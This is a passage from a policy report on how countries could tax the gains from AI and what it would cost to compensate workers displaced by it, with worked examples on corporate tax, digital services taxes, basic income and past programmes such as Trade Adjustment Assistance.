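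The United States taxes foreign customers' payments at about 14%, which gives American companies a reason to own their software at home. *Weighing the risk*, by three advisers at the accountancy firm Deloitte (Bedford, Scheibe and Williams, 2026), reports that recent American tax changes are encouraging multinationals to reconsider US-centred arrangements for intellectual property, and that European tax authorities are responding. It makes little difference to the French treasury whether the profit on a French contract ends up in Bermuda or California.

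A chapter of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) uses estimates from past tax changes and model simulations to examine how one country's corporate tax affects other countries. It treats the income that multinationals report in each country separately from the location and size of their investments. According to Anadolu Agency's *IMF warns debt-financed tax cuts increase global interest rates*, multinationals produce more than 20% of world GDP and earn about 15% of corporate profits. A one-percentage-point rise in a country's corporate tax rate relative to rates elsewhere reduces foreign direct investment by a total of about 0.5% of GDP over three years.

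The lost investment would reduce corporate tax revenue only slightly. A government that collects 3% of GDP from a 25% corporate tax would gain about 0.12% of GDP a year from raising the rate by one percentage point if companies did not respond. If the missing investment would have earned 10% a year, the tax on it would have been about 0.01% of GDP. The country also loses output and wages, but the larger threat to corporate tax revenue is that companies move profits abroad on paper while keeping their offices and factories where they are.

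*Taxation and the Global Allocation of Intangibles*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve system, finds that tax differences strongly affect companies' transfers of patents across borders, especially between parts of the same multinational. Sales to unrelated companies depend more on how well the buyer's country protects patents. In the paper's simulations, similar tax rates across countries and stricter enforcement both reduce profit shifting, while a global minimum tax has limited effects.

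*The Elasticity of Corporate Taxable Income Across Countries* (Agostini, Asatryan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that when the share of profit a company keeps after tax falls by 1%, the profit it reports falls by 0.79% on average, with country estimates ranging from 0.08% to 1.9%. At the average, raising the tax rate from 25% to 30% would bring in an extra €3.40 per €100 of profit, compared with €5 if reported profits did not change. At the highest estimate, it would bring in only €1.30. The estimates come from companies that report profits close to zero, most of which are probably small and local, so they may understate how much AI multinationals would respond.

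Poorer countries seem to lose the most. A 2014 IMF paper, summarised in International Tax Review's *The IMF's new paper on spillovers*, found that when all other countries cut their corporate tax rates by one percentage point, a typical country's taxable profits shrink by 3.7%, and that such effects are two to three times as large in developing countries. In 2019 the IMF estimated that countries outside the OECD lose about $200 billion a year, or 1.3% of GDP, to profit shifting, according to Tax Research UK's *The IMF says it's time for tax reform* (2019). Both estimates predate the minimum tax. The 2026 chapter also finds that stronger rules against tax avoidance protect revenue and support output.

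### The 15% minimum tax

Nearly 140 countries agreed in October 2021 on a minimum corporate tax of 15%, according to the World Bank. The rules cover corporate groups with annual sales of at least €750 million, and the first countries began applying them in 2024.

Suppose such a group books €100 million of profit in a country that taxes it at 5%. Governments may now collect the missing 10%, which is €10 million, or slightly less because the rules exempt a small return on staff and physical assets. The low-tax country has the first claim. If it does not collect the money, the country of the group's parent company may. If neither collects it, other countries where the group operates can share it according to the staff and physical assets the group has in each.

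No country receives top-up tax just because a company has customers there. In the French example, Ireland already taxes the reseller's margin at 15%, so nobody owes a top-up on it. France gains only indirectly, because multinationals have less reason to move French profits to places that used to tax them at 5%.

The OECD (2026) estimates that the minimum tax will eventually raise average effective tax rates across countries by 2.8 to 3.7 percentage points. In the tax's first year, affected companies' effective rates rose relative to other companies', and the OECD found no statistically significant drop in their investment or employment, though one year is too short to show much about investment.

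The United States never adopted the rules. President Trump declared in January 2025 that the agreement had no force there, and Congress then considered a surtax on investors from countries whose taxes it thought unfair to American companies. In June 2025 the other members of the Group of Seven offered to exempt American multinationals if Congress dropped the surtax, and Congress dropped it. The wider group of countries adopted the arrangement in January 2026 as the Side-by-Side Package, on the grounds that the United States has minimum taxes of its own.

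Under the package, other countries can no longer top up the tax on an American group's profits in the United States or in third countries. Low-tax countries can still top up the tax on profits that American groups book with them. Dyrda, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Global Ripple Effects of Corporate Tax Reforms*, find that these remaining top-up taxes reduce both GDP and tax revenue in the United States.

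The exemption removed one way a customer country might have taxed an undertaxed AI company. If an American group paid 8% tax on $10 billion of profit at home, the 7% shortfall from the 15% minimum would be $700 million. A country could have collected $70 million of that if it had a tenth of the group's staff and assets in the countries sharing the money. Actual amounts would often have been lower, because the rules treat much postponed tax as already paid.

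### The plan to tax by customers

The OECD also had a plan to let countries tax multinationals that sell to their residents but are based elsewhere. It would have covered companies with sales above €20 billion and profits above 10% of sales. Countries would have shared the right to tax a quarter of each company's profit above that 10%, in proportion to its sales in each country.

If an AI supplier had €100 billion of sales, 4% of them in France, and €30 billion of profit, its profit above 10% of sales would be €20 billion. A quarter of that is €5 billion, and France's 4% share would be €200 million. At a 25% tax rate, France would collect €50 million on €4 billion of French sales. OpenAI and Anthropic would owe nothing under this plan until they had large profits.

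In practice the treaty cannot take effect without the United States, where two-thirds of the Senate would have to approve it, and countries missed the June 2024 deadline for signing it. By January 2026 Alvarez & Marsal described the talks as stalled and saw renewed interest in other ways to tax digital business. These include rules that base taxing rights on sales or users, and a tax convention being negotiated at the United Nations, though the United States left those talks in 2025. In late October 2026 the countries in the OECD's tax group asked the OECD to draw up a plan for further work on taxing the digital economy, according to Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*, but the request does not set a tax.

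### Digital services taxes

Several governments have introduced digital services taxes without waiting for a treaty. These taxes take a percentage of a company's sales to local customers, so officials don't need to know where it books its profit. France charges 3% on online advertising and marketplaces, and Britain charges 2% on search engines, social media and marketplaces. If France extended its tax to AI, the retailer's €50,000 contract would bring in €1,500. On €4 billion of French sales, the tax would raise €120 million, more than twice what the OECD's plan would have given France on the same sales.

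Companies can pass these taxes on to their customers, as they could a token tax. After France and Britain introduced theirs, Amazon raised the fees it charges sellers there, and Google added a surcharge to British advertising bills. The taxes also take a larger share of profit from companies with low margins. A 3% tax on sales takes 30% of profit at a company with a 10% margin but only 5% at one with a 60% margin, so it is a poor way to tax economic rents.

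These taxes have led to repeated American trade threats. In December 2019 the United States proposed tariffs of up to 100% on $2.4 billion of French goods, including champagne and cheese, and then suspended them. India ended its 6% levy on online advertising in April 2025 while negotiating with Washington. That June, Canada withdrew its tax a day before the first payments were due, after President Trump had broken off trade talks over it. Britain kept its tax through a trade deal that year, and France's constitutional court upheld the French tax in September.

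The French tax raised about €750 million in 2024, or 0.03% of GDP. But France sells nearly €50 billion of goods a year to the United States, so an extra 10% tariff on all of them could cost exporters and their American customers up to €5 billion a year. A tax on AI would have to raise much more to be worth that risk for the revenue alone.

Hebous, Crowley and colleagues (2026), in the IMF paper *Taxing Cross-Border Services*, compare these taxes with VAT, withholding taxes, rules on when a foreign company becomes taxable, and limits on deducting payments to affiliates from taxable profit. They argue that governments should judge each tax by who finally pays it and consider the taxes together because they interact. Their main conclusion is that wider use of taxes charged where customers are, such as VAT, would solve many of the problems better than narrow taxes on digital companies.

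VAT has a gap here because it taxes what people spend in France, and an American shareholder who receives the profit on a French contract will mostly spend it in the United States.

### What foreign ownership costs the budget

*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* gives an idea of how large this gap could be. Its European model found that budgets improved when governments held public services fixed, but that result depended on Europeans owning all the new machines and software. Bastani and colleagues also run a version in which residents keep their existing capital and foreign investors finance all the capital that automation adds.

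About a fifth of capital income, or 11% of value added, then goes abroad. The government loses the 19.6% tax on that income, worth about 2.2 points of value added, and roughly as much again in consumption tax because the owners spend the money elsewhere. With fixed services, the budget worsens by 2.9 points instead of improving by 1.5. It also worsens by 2.9 points if services follow demand, because residents' incomes barely grow and they ask for few extra services.

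Much depends on which country taxes the new capital:

| Who owns the new capital, and who taxes it | Change in deficit if services follow demand | Change in deficit if services stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | +0.9 | −1.5 |
| Foreigners, taxed where the owners live | +2.9 | +2.9 |
| Foreigners, taxed where the capital works | +0.8 | +0.2 |

With fixed services, the right to tax capital where it is used is worth 2.7 points of value added, or about 2.4% of GDP a year. That is four-fifths of the cost of a five-year programme that spends 3% of GDP a year on displaced workers.

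Current rules put Europe somewhere between the last two rows. If an American company builds a data centre near Paris, France taxes the profit of the subsidiary that runs it, though the arm's-length price determines how much profit that is. If the software runs on servers in Virginia, France taxes none of the profit. The model also leaves out income that Europeans receive from abroad. Many of them own American technology shares, directly or through pension funds, and their governments can tax some of that income.

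### Hosts, buyers and exporters of office work

| Position | Examples | AI gains it can tax | What it cannot tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host of AI companies | United States | Suppliers' profits, share gains, employers' savings | Gains of untaxed or foreign shareholders |
| Rich buyer | France, Germany, Japan | Employers' savings, sales offices, local data centres | Most of the suppliers' profits |
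| Exporter of office services | India, the Philippines, Kenya | Savings of local firms, local data centres | Suppliers' profits and the savings of foreign clients |

Tax on foreign sales gives the host country only a small advantage. If American AI companies earned $200 billion a year from customers abroad, the 14% rate would raise $28 billion, less than 0.1% of American GDP. The United States gains more from the wealth of shareholders and the pay of AI employees, most of whom live there.

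A small country can gain a lot of tax revenue when profits end up there. Ireland collected about €28 billion in corporate tax in 2024, excluding back taxes from Apple, or more than €5,000 per resident. A large part came from a few American multinationals. Bastani and colleagues note that profit shifting also inflates Ireland's recorded output, which distorts the country's result in their model.

A rich country that buys AI from abroad still has a large tax base. It can tax what employers save by automating, its residents' foreign shares and, above all, consumption. Its government could also own shares in AI companies, as Norway's sovereign wealth fund does, and the United States does not tax most dividends that foreign governments receive on such shares. An indebted government would have to borrow to buy them.

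Countries that export office services are in a different position. Suppose an American insurer closes its call centre in Manila and buys AI from a company in California. Because the customer and the supplier are both American, no payment enters or leaves the Philippines, and a digital services tax, a withholding tax, VAT and the OECD's plan would all raise nothing for it. Most proposals to tax AI where it is used assume that jobs disappear in the customer's country, but here they disappear in the Philippines.

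The direct tax loss would be modest. A Filipino call-centre worker on 400,000 pesos a year, about $7,000, pays roughly 22,500 pesos in income tax and perhaps 20,000 more in VAT. If half of the industry's 1.8 million workers lost such jobs and found no other work, the government would lose about 0.14% of GDP. The country would lose far more in export earnings. The industry brought in about $38 billion in 2024, around 8% of GDP, which helps pay for imports and foreign debt. Taxes on local consumers cannot replace those dollars.

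One proposal is unitary taxation, which treats a multinational as a single company and divides its worldwide profit among countries by a formula, usually based on staff and assets as well as sales. The campaign group Tax Justice Network estimates in *The 500 billion dollar decision for the world* (2026) that lower-middle-income countries would gain $61 billion a year, tripling the corporate tax they collect from multinationals, and that low-income countries would gain $4 billion, more than quintupling theirs. These estimates imply that lower-middle-income countries now collect about $30 billion a year and low-income countries less than $1 billion.

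These gains come from today's multinationals, many of which employ large numbers of people in poorer countries. An AI company may have almost no staff there. If a call-centre operator replaced its workers with software, the country's share would shrink under any formula that counts staff. A formula that counts only sales would give the Philippines nothing from the insurer's contract.

These countries can tax the AI that their own people and firms use. The Philippines has charged its 12% VAT on foreign digital services since 2025. Kenya assumes that a foreign digital company's profit is 10% of its Kenyan sales and taxes that at 30%, so the company owes 3% of those sales whether or not it reports a profit. But Kenya spends around a third of its revenue on interest, and Kenyan customers may pay much of the tax through higher prices.

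A host country can also tax the land, electricity and profits of data centres once they are built, but countries first compete to attract them. In its February 2026 budget, India offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 on services they sell abroad from Indian data centres. India may gain construction work and some local income, but it has given up much of the revenue it could have raised from hosting the data centres.

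Better collection of existing taxes may be worth more than any of these. Lawder reports an IMF comparison in which a country whose tax administration is stronger than two-thirds of others collects 1.7 percentage points of GDP more than one stronger than only a third. For the Philippines, a gain of that size would be about twelve times the revenue lost in the call-centre example. Better administration may not cause the whole difference, since countries with strong tax offices tend to have other advantages. Building a good tax office also takes years.

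## What compensation would cost

The cost of compensating displaced workers depends on how much they lose and how much of the loss a government replaces. Losses often continue after workers find new jobs, because many never return to their old pay.

### What displaced workers lose

The best-known estimate of what displaced workers lose comes from Pennsylvania in the 1980s. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) found that long-serving workers who left struggling firms lost an average of 25% of their annual earnings in the long run. The 1992 working-paper version used payroll records from 1974 to 1986 to compare 9,568 workers who left their employer between 1980 and 1986 with 14,028 who stayed. All of them had been with the same firm since at least 1974. To separate layoffs from resignations, it looked at firms that had shrunk by more than 30% since the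 late 1970s.

Workers who left those firms began to earn less than expected about three years before they lost their jobs. Six years after the loss, they still earned about $1,500 a quarter less than expected, in 1987 dollars, and the gap had narrowed little since the third year. Workers who left healthier firms returned to their expected earnings within three to five years.

The loss depended on the kind of work people left and the kind they found. Five years on, workers from finance and services were losing about $2,500 a year, compared with $11,200 for metalworkers. Factory workers who found other factory jobs lost about a fifth of their pay, but those who had to leave manufacturing lost 38%. AI that made a whole occupation unnecessary would force more people to switch to a different kind of work. The study also left out anyone who went a full calendar year without wages, so the 25% figure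 excludes people who never worked again.

Later estimates are lower. Couch and Placzek (2010), in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers Revisited*, used the same kind of records to study mass layoffs in Connecticut between 1993 and 2004. Earnings fell by more than 30% at first and were still as much as 15% lower six years later. The state of the economy explains much of the variation in losses. According to UConn Today, a follow-up study by Couch and others found losses of 20% or more after six years for people laid off in a recession and negligible losses for those laid off in an expansion.

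Losing a job to technology seems to do more lasting damage than losing one for other reasons. *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the 'scarring' effects* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a study in which Goldman Sachs economists followed more than 20,000 Americans over four decades. Over ten years, the real earnings of workers displaced by technology grew by nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who kept their jobs, and by 5 points less than those of other displaced workers. Young, urban and college-educated workers lost about half as much as the rest.

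Economists cannot yet measure the equivalent loss for AI, because too few people have clearly lost jobs to it. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found no economy-wide displacement in American payroll data up to June 2026, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than it would have been had it kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed work. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, finds that unemployment has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed workers and 0.85 among the least exposed.

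Job loss has become more costly in general, though. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026) counts 3.3 million Americans who lost jobs between 2023 and 2025 that they had held for at least three years. By January 2026, about 66% of them had new work. Of those who had moved from one full-time job to another, 49% earned as much as before, down from 62% in the survey two years earlier.

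### Four programmes for the United States

The calculations below assume that AI displaces 10% of the American workforce within a year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) puts the labour force at 170.7 million in October, so about 17 million people would be displaced. If none of them found work, unemployment would rise from 4.1% to about 14%. Average pay in private companies is $1,307 a week, or about $68,000 a year. GDP is about $32 trillion, and CBO's February baseline puts federal revenue at about $5.6 trillion.

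State unemployment benefits average around $480 a week and usually last no more than 26 weeks. Paying them for a full year would cost about $25,000 per person, or $426 billion for 17 million people. Half of that would pay for the weeks beyond the first 26.

If displaced workers' new pay is 25% lower, as in Pennsylvania, they lose $17,000 a year, and wage insurance that covers half the loss pays $8,500. If it is 15% lower, as in Connecticut, the insurance pays $5,100. Both payments are probably overestimates, because the studies compare workers' pay with what they would have earned, including later raises, while wage insurance is usually based on the gap between the old wage and the new one.

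Full replacement pays each person the whole $68,000. A basic income goes to everyone, employed or not. The Bureau counts 275.7 million people aged 16 and over, about 267 million of them adults.

| Programme | Recipients | Payment a year | Annual cost | Share of GDP | Share of federal revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage insurance, half the gap | 17 million | $8,500 | $145 billion | 0.5% | 3% |
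| Unemployment insurance, 52 weeks | 17 million | $25,000 | $426 billion | 1.3% | 8% |
| Full wage replacement | 17 million | $68,000 | $1.16 trillion | 3.6% | 21% |
| Basic income, $1,000 a month | 267 million | $12,000 | $3.2 trillion | 10% | 57% |
| Basic income, $2,500 a month | 267 million | $30,000 | $8.0 trillion | 25% | 143% |

The smaller basic income costs nearly three times as much as full wage replacement but gives each displaced worker less than a fifth as much. Only about $1 in every $16 it pays out goes to someone who has lost a job.

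In practice, wage insurance and unemployment insurance would work together. Suppose 66% of displaced workers found new jobs, as in the latest survey, and drew wage insurance, while the rest drew unemployment benefits for a full year. The two programs would together cost about $240 billion, or 0.75% of GDP.

These costs cover only the payments. An unmarried worker on average pay and their employer together owe about $16,500 a year in federal income and payroll tax. While all 17 million were out of work, the government would lose another $280 billion a year, or 0.9% of GDP, minus whatever tax it collected on the profits from AI.

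### Choices that change the bill

The cost depends more on how long workers receive support than on how many lose their jobs. Suppose AI displaces the same 17 million people over ten years, at 1.7 million a year. If each receives two years of unemployment benefits, the government supports 3.4 million people at a time, at $85 billion a year. If support lasts until retirement, the annual cost climbs to $426 billion by the tenth year and stays high for decades. Goldman Sachs expects AI to displace 6% to 7% of workers over about ten years but to raise the unemployment rate by only 0.6 percentage points, because most displaced workers would find other work. That is about one million extra unemployed people at any time, and a year of benefits for them would cost $26 billion, less than 0.1% of GDP.

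Even now, many unemployed Americans would run out of benefits before finding work. In the Bureau's October figures, 28% of unemployed people had been out of work for 27 weeks or more, which is longer than benefits usually last.

**Targeting** can reduce the cost further, at the risk of missing people who need help. *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) counts 37.1 million American workers in highly exposed jobs. About 26.5 million of them are in occupations whose workers are generally well placed to find another job. Another 6.1 million, mostly clerical and administrative workers, have little capacity to adapt because of age, low savings, narrow skills or a lack of local jobs, and 86% of them are women. Replacing the full wages of these 6.1 million would cost about $415 billion a year at average pay, slightly less than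 a year of ordinary benefits for 17 million people. Clerical workers earn less than average, so the real cost would be lower. But basing eligibility on occupational averages would exclude some people in the better-placed occupations who have no savings and no prospect of another job.

**Take-up** is the share of eligible people who claim a benefit. If only 60% of displaced workers claimed unemployment benefits, the cost would drop from $426 billion to about $256 billion. Some of that saving would come from people who needed the money but did not know they qualified. Nearly everyone would receive a basic income, since they would not have to prove they were eligible.

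Taxing the benefit would return some of the money. The federal government already taxes unemployment benefits as income. If it taxed full wage replacement the same way, a single person with no other income would pay back about $6,100 of the $68,000, and the net cost would fall to about 3.3% of GDP. Taxing back a basic income could recover much more. A flat tax of about 12% on all personal income, which totals around $26 trillion, would fund $12,000 per adult. Someone with an income of $68,000 would pay about $8,400 and receive $12,000, and anyone with an income above roughly $97,000 would pay more than they received. The government would still have to raise the whole $3.2 trillion, even though most people's own taxes would cover much of their benefit.

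Replacing existing benefits lowers the cost of a basic income but leaves some recipients no better off. More than 65 million adults receive Social Security. If a $12,000 basic income replaced the first $12,000 of their benefits, the government would save up to about $800 billion, reducing the net cost to about 7.5% of GDP, but those recipients would gain nothing. If the basic income also replaced unemployment insurance, a displaced worker who would have received $25,000 in a year would get $12,000 instead.

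### A basic income in France and Kenya

France already guarantees a single adult with no other income about €650 a month. Paying that to all of France's roughly 55 million adults would cost about €430 billion a year, or 14% of GDP, about what the country spends on pensions. It would take more than a quarter of government revenue. Each further €100 a month would cost another 2.2% of GDP.

Targeted support would also cost more in France than in the United States. French unemployment insurance normally pays 57% of previous gross pay, for up to 18 months if the worker is under 55. If a tenth of the labour force, about 3.2 million people, claimed it after earning average pay, a year of benefits would cost about 2.6% of GDP, twice the American figure. French law already provides these benefits, whereas Congress would have to vote to lengthen American ones.

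Kenya could pay only a small basic income. In a long-running trial there, the charity GiveDirectly set payments at 2,250 shillings a month, about $17 at recent exchange rates. Paying the same amount to some 30 million adults would cost about 810 billion shillings a year, a little over 4% of GDP but about a quarter of government revenue. Interest payments already take around a third of revenue. Targeting workers who lose their jobs would be difficult because most Kenyans work informally and do not appear in payroll records.

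### How the funding changes a basic income

In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) use a model rather than data to examine what happens to a basic income as machines take over more of the economy. They give no cost estimates. They define transformative AI as software that lets machines do every economically valuable task better than people.

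In their model, a basic income does not by itself reduce inequality, because an equal payment leaves the dollar differences between people's incomes unchanged. Its effect on inequality depends on who pays for it. But an equal payment does reduce the ratio between incomes. If a person with $20,000 and another with $200,000 each receive $12,000, the gap is still $180,000, but the richer person now has about 6.6 times as much instead of ten. For a displaced worker with no income, the payment matters a great deal whoever funds it.

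Growiec and colleagues then compare sources of funding. Output requires physical capital, such as chips and robots, and instructions from people or AI. Software spreads almost instantly to any machine that can run it, so once AI can do everything, physical capital is the scarce input and its owners receive nearly all income. A tax on capital can therefore pay for a basic income permanently. A token tax could reduce inequality even more at first, because a few people own most of the AI companies, but it raises less and less as software's share of income shrinks towards zero. Revenue from an actual token tax would probably fall less, since the price of a token also covers the hardware that produces it.

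A consumption tax also reduces inequality in the model, but by less than a capital tax. Growiec and colleagues leave saving decisions mostly outside their model, so it cannot show how much a high capital tax would discourage investment. Korinek and Lockwood put consumption taxes first because of this harm. Growiec and colleagues do accept that owners could move capital abroad, so they think capital taxes would need international cooperation.

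Their other favoured policy, universal basic capital, gives everyone a share of capital income through holdings that nobody can sell or accumulate. The payments grow automatically with the capital stock, whereas a fixed basic income shrinks as a share of GDP as the economy grows. At 5% growth a year, a payment that costs 10% of GDP today would cost less than 4% in 20 years. That would help an indebted government, but people who relied on the payment would fall steadily behind.

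Taxing wages to pay for a basic income would work against its purpose. Americans earn about $11 trillion a year in wages, so paying each adult $12,000 a year would require an extra 29% tax on wages. If automation cut total wages by a tenth, the rate would have to rise to 32%.

### What fits into an indebted budget

CBO expects a federal deficit of 5.8% of GDP in 2026, including 3.2 points of interest. Wage insurance for all 17 million workers would cost about a seventh as much as the interest and raise the deficit to 6.3%. A year of unemployment benefits would instead raise it to 7.1%. The United States could borrow for either if the payments were temporary. A permanent programme of that size would need some new revenue, but the amount is plausible, since a 5% consumption tax would raise about 1.25% of GDP.

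Full wage replacement would cost more than the government pays in interest and raise the deficit to 9.4%. Both levels of basic income would cost far more than the government could ordinarily borrow. The smaller would nearly triple the deficit, and the larger would cost more than the government's entire revenue.

France's deficit is about 5.4% of GDP, and a surge in unemployment claims would raise it to around 8% before counting lost contributions. A basic income at the French minimum would need new taxes or cuts to other benefits from the first month. Kenya would need new revenue even for its small version, because the payments would cost about three-quarters as much as the interest on its debt.

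Almost any government could afford to start with a small program. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, in *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy*, suggest introducing wage insurance and better training on a small scale now, so that the government can expand them if AI displaces many people. At the recent rate, about 1.1 million long-serving American workers lose their jobs each year. If two-thirds found new work and drew $8,500 a year in wage insurance for two years, the program would cost about $12 billion a year, or 0.04% of GDP.

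### Whether transfers pay for part of themselves

Displaced workers would spend most of any compensation they receive, which supports other people's jobs and the tax revenue those jobs bring in. The economists Peter Ganong and Pascal Noel used bank records to show that unemployed Americans cut their spending by about 12% when their benefits ran out. After the 2009 stimulus, CBO estimated that each dollar of transfers to individuals raised GDP by between $0.40 and $2.10. Since the federal government collects about 17.5 cents of each dollar of GDP, it would get back between 7 and 37 cents of each dollar it paid out.

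At the middle of that range, a $426 billion unemployment programme would cost about $330 billion after the extra revenue. That revenue depends on idle workers and businesses meeting the extra demand. If inflation were already above target, as it is in the United States now, the central bank would probably raise interest rates and cancel most of the gain.

Payments had a larger effect in rural Kenya, where GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,000 poor households. Economists estimated that local output rose by about $2.50 for every dollar given. Foreign donors funded the payments. If the Kenyan government taxed its own citizens to fund them, the taxes would reduce spending in the economy while the payments increased it.

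### Whether transfers reduce work

Growiec and colleagues report that participants in basic income experiments generally worked only slightly less and had better well-being and more secure incomes. No country has run a permanent basic income, so the evidence comes from trials whose participants knew the money would end.

One of the largest basic income trials, partly funded by Sam Altman, paid 1,000 Americans on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years. The recipients worked about 1.3 hours less a week than a comparison group of 2,000 people who received $50 a month, and were 2 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force. They also earned about $1,500 a year less, not counting the payments. The government would lose roughly $400 a year in tax on those earnings, which would add about 3% to the cost of a $12,000 basic income. In a German trial that paid about €1,200 a month for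 three years, recipients did not work fewer hours than the comparison group, but only a little over 100 people received the money.

Donors paid for these trials, so none tested the taxes that a national programme would need. A worker in the 12% income tax bracket now keeps about 80 cents of each extra dollar of wages. With the additional 29% wage tax, that worker would keep about 51 cents, and the tax would probably discourage work more than the payment itself would.

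Longer unemployment benefits also lead some people to take longer to find work. Lawrence Katz and Bruce Meyer estimated in 1990 that each extra week of available benefits lengthens unemployment by a fifth of a week or slightly less, so extending benefits from 26 to 52 weeks would add four or five weeks. If AI has left more people looking for work than there are vacancies, the economy loses less from this, because when one person searches less hard, someone else usually takes the job.

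## Whether past programmes reached displaced workers

A government that can afford compensation still has to get it to the right people. For sixty years the United States ran Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), a programme for workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition. It rarely cost more than $1 billion a year, so money was not the obstacle, but most of the workers Congress meant to help received nothing from it.

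### Trade Adjustment Assistance, 1962 to 2022

President Kennedy proposed Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) to win support for lower tariffs. Workers qualified if they could show that imports resulting from a trade agreement were the major cause of their job loss. They could receive up to 75% of their old wage for a year, including ordinary unemployment benefits, plus free training and money for moving. *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026), a history by the Washington research group Equitable Growth, reports that officials received 26 applications in the first six years and approved none. The first approvals came in November 1969.

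Congress loosened the eligibility test for Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) in 1974, and officials certified 1.3 million workers between 1975 and 1981, nearly 700,000 of them in 1980. The Reagan administration cut the payments and judged claims more strictly, and the approval rate fell from 81% in 1980 to below 15% in the next two years. Congress enlarged TAA again in 1993 and 2002, when trade deals were under debate, and in 2009, during the recession, when service workers became eligible for the first time. In the 2010 financial year, officials certified about 280,000 people, the most since 1980.

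In its later years TAA paid for training and gave trainees a weekly allowance equal to their unemployment benefit, for up to 130 weeks including the time on ordinary benefit. *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman 2018) puts the median cost per recipient at about $7,500 a year for training and $15,000 for the allowance. The programme spent $9.2 billion on 341,311 people between 2009 and 2022, or about $27,000 each (Hyman, Kovak and Leive 2024, *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*).

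That is a reasonable sum per person, but few people received it. A worker's employer, union, colleagues or local job centre first had to file a petition, and investigators in Washington had to decide whether trade had caused the layoffs. The worker then had to enrol. Hyman counts 8.2 million workers covered by petitions between 1974 and 2016, of whom officials certified about 63%. He also cites an estimate that 25% to 45% of workers offered benefits took them up. If those shares are typical, 16% to 28% of the workers covered by petitions received benefits, and workers for whom nobody filed a petition received none.

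The U.S. Department of Labor's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program Impacts of Program Termination* (2025) gives a more favourable figure of over five million workers served since 1974. That is about the number officials certified, so probably far fewer received benefits.

The last renewal of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), in 2015, had an expiry date. The programme shrank in July 2021 and closed to new applicants in July 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers* (2022). It had 6,886 participants left in the 2023 financial year. A House bill of March 2026, the *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act* (2026), would revive it, but according to a U.S. Department of Labor notice, the department still may not accept new petitions. The Trump administration has proposed to finish winding the programme down.

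### The China shock

The hardest test of TAA came when Chinese imports surged in the 1990s and 2000s. *The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013) compared 722 local labour markets between 1990 and 2007, some with many factories making goods that China began to export and others with few. It used China's sales to other rich countries to separate the growth in China's capacity from changes in American demand.

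For every $1,000 of extra Chinese imports per worker, local wage income fell by $549 a year per working-age adult. Between 2000 and 2007 the average area's exposure rose by about $1,800 per worker, which implies an average loss of up to $1,000 a year per working-age adult, counting those whose jobs had nothing to do with trade. Few people moved away. Public transfers rose by about $58 per resident for each extra $1,000 of imports per worker, and very little of the increase came from the programme for workers displaced by trade.

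| Public programme | Extra spending per resident a year, for each $1,000 of imports per worker |
|---|---|
| Medical care, mainly Medicare and Medicaid | $18.27 |
| Social Security retirement pensions | $10.00 |
| Disability benefits | $8.40 |
| Income support for poor households | $7.20 |
| Education and training | $3.71 |
| Unemployment insurance | $3.42 |
| TAA | $0.23 |
| All transfers, including others | $57.73 |

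Some of these estimates are imprecise, including those for medical care, unemployment insurance and TAA. The $58 in transfers is averaged over all residents, including children and pensioners, while the lost wages are averaged over working-age adults. Working-age adults were a little under two-thirds of the population, so the lost wages come to about $350 per resident, and transfers replaced roughly a sixth of that. Nearly a third of the transfers were medical care, which households could not use for other expenses such as a mortgage.

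About one in ten people who lost work went on disability insurance. To qualify, they had to show that they could not hold a job, so the government supported them only if they did not return to work.

Spending on the US Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) programme rose faster in percentage terms than spending on any other programme, so the money went to the right places, but it started from only about $2 per resident. Chinese imports eliminated as many as two million US jobs in the early to mid-2000s, but from 2004 to 2006 TAA covered about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year entered training.

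### The European fund

The European Union set up a similar fund in 2006 for people who lost their jobs because of changes in world trade, as the European Commission's *Report from the Commission on the ex post evaluation* (2021) describes. This fund, the European Globalisation Adjustment Fund for Displaced Workers, has since dropped the requirement that made TAA so difficult. Since 2021 it has covered large layoffs whatever their cause, and the usual minimum has fallen from 500 lost jobs to 200, according to a mid-term evaluation by the Commission.

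Governments still use the EU's globalisation adjustment fund very little. It can spend €210 million a year and covers 60% to 85% of the cost of helping people find work or start a business, according to EU Funding Overview's *European Globalisation Adjustment Fund for Displaced Workers (EGF)*. National governments have to apply and pay the rest. From 2007 to the early 2020s the fund committed nearly €700 million to help about 170,000 people, roughly €4,000 each and around €45 million a year. If 1% of the EU's workforce lost their jobs in one year, the whole annual budget would come to about €100 for each of them.

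The European Commission's *Eight in ten workers find a job after receiving support* (2025) reports that 81% of the people helped were in a new job within 18 months. Many would have found one anyway, and the figure does not show how many.

### German coal

Germany treated its coal workers far more generously. A 2020 law requires the country to close its last coal power station by 2038. According to Eurofound, workers in coal plants and lignite mines who are at least 58 and lose their jobs by the end of 2043 can draw an allowance for up to five years, until their pension begins. The government set aside €5 billion for the allowance. Von Lampe (2024) explains in *Coal phase-out could be cheaper than currently implemented in Germany* that it lets people stop working at 58 with no deduction from their pensions.

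Berlin promised the coal regions far more. Fortune (2020) reported a promise of up to €40 billion, on top of €4.35 billion for the owners of the power stations. According to Clean Energy Wire, €14 billion of the regions' money goes to the states concerned, and the federal government spends the rest itself on projects such as railways and research institutes. About 20,000 people worked in the lignite industry when Berlin made these promises, according to DW.

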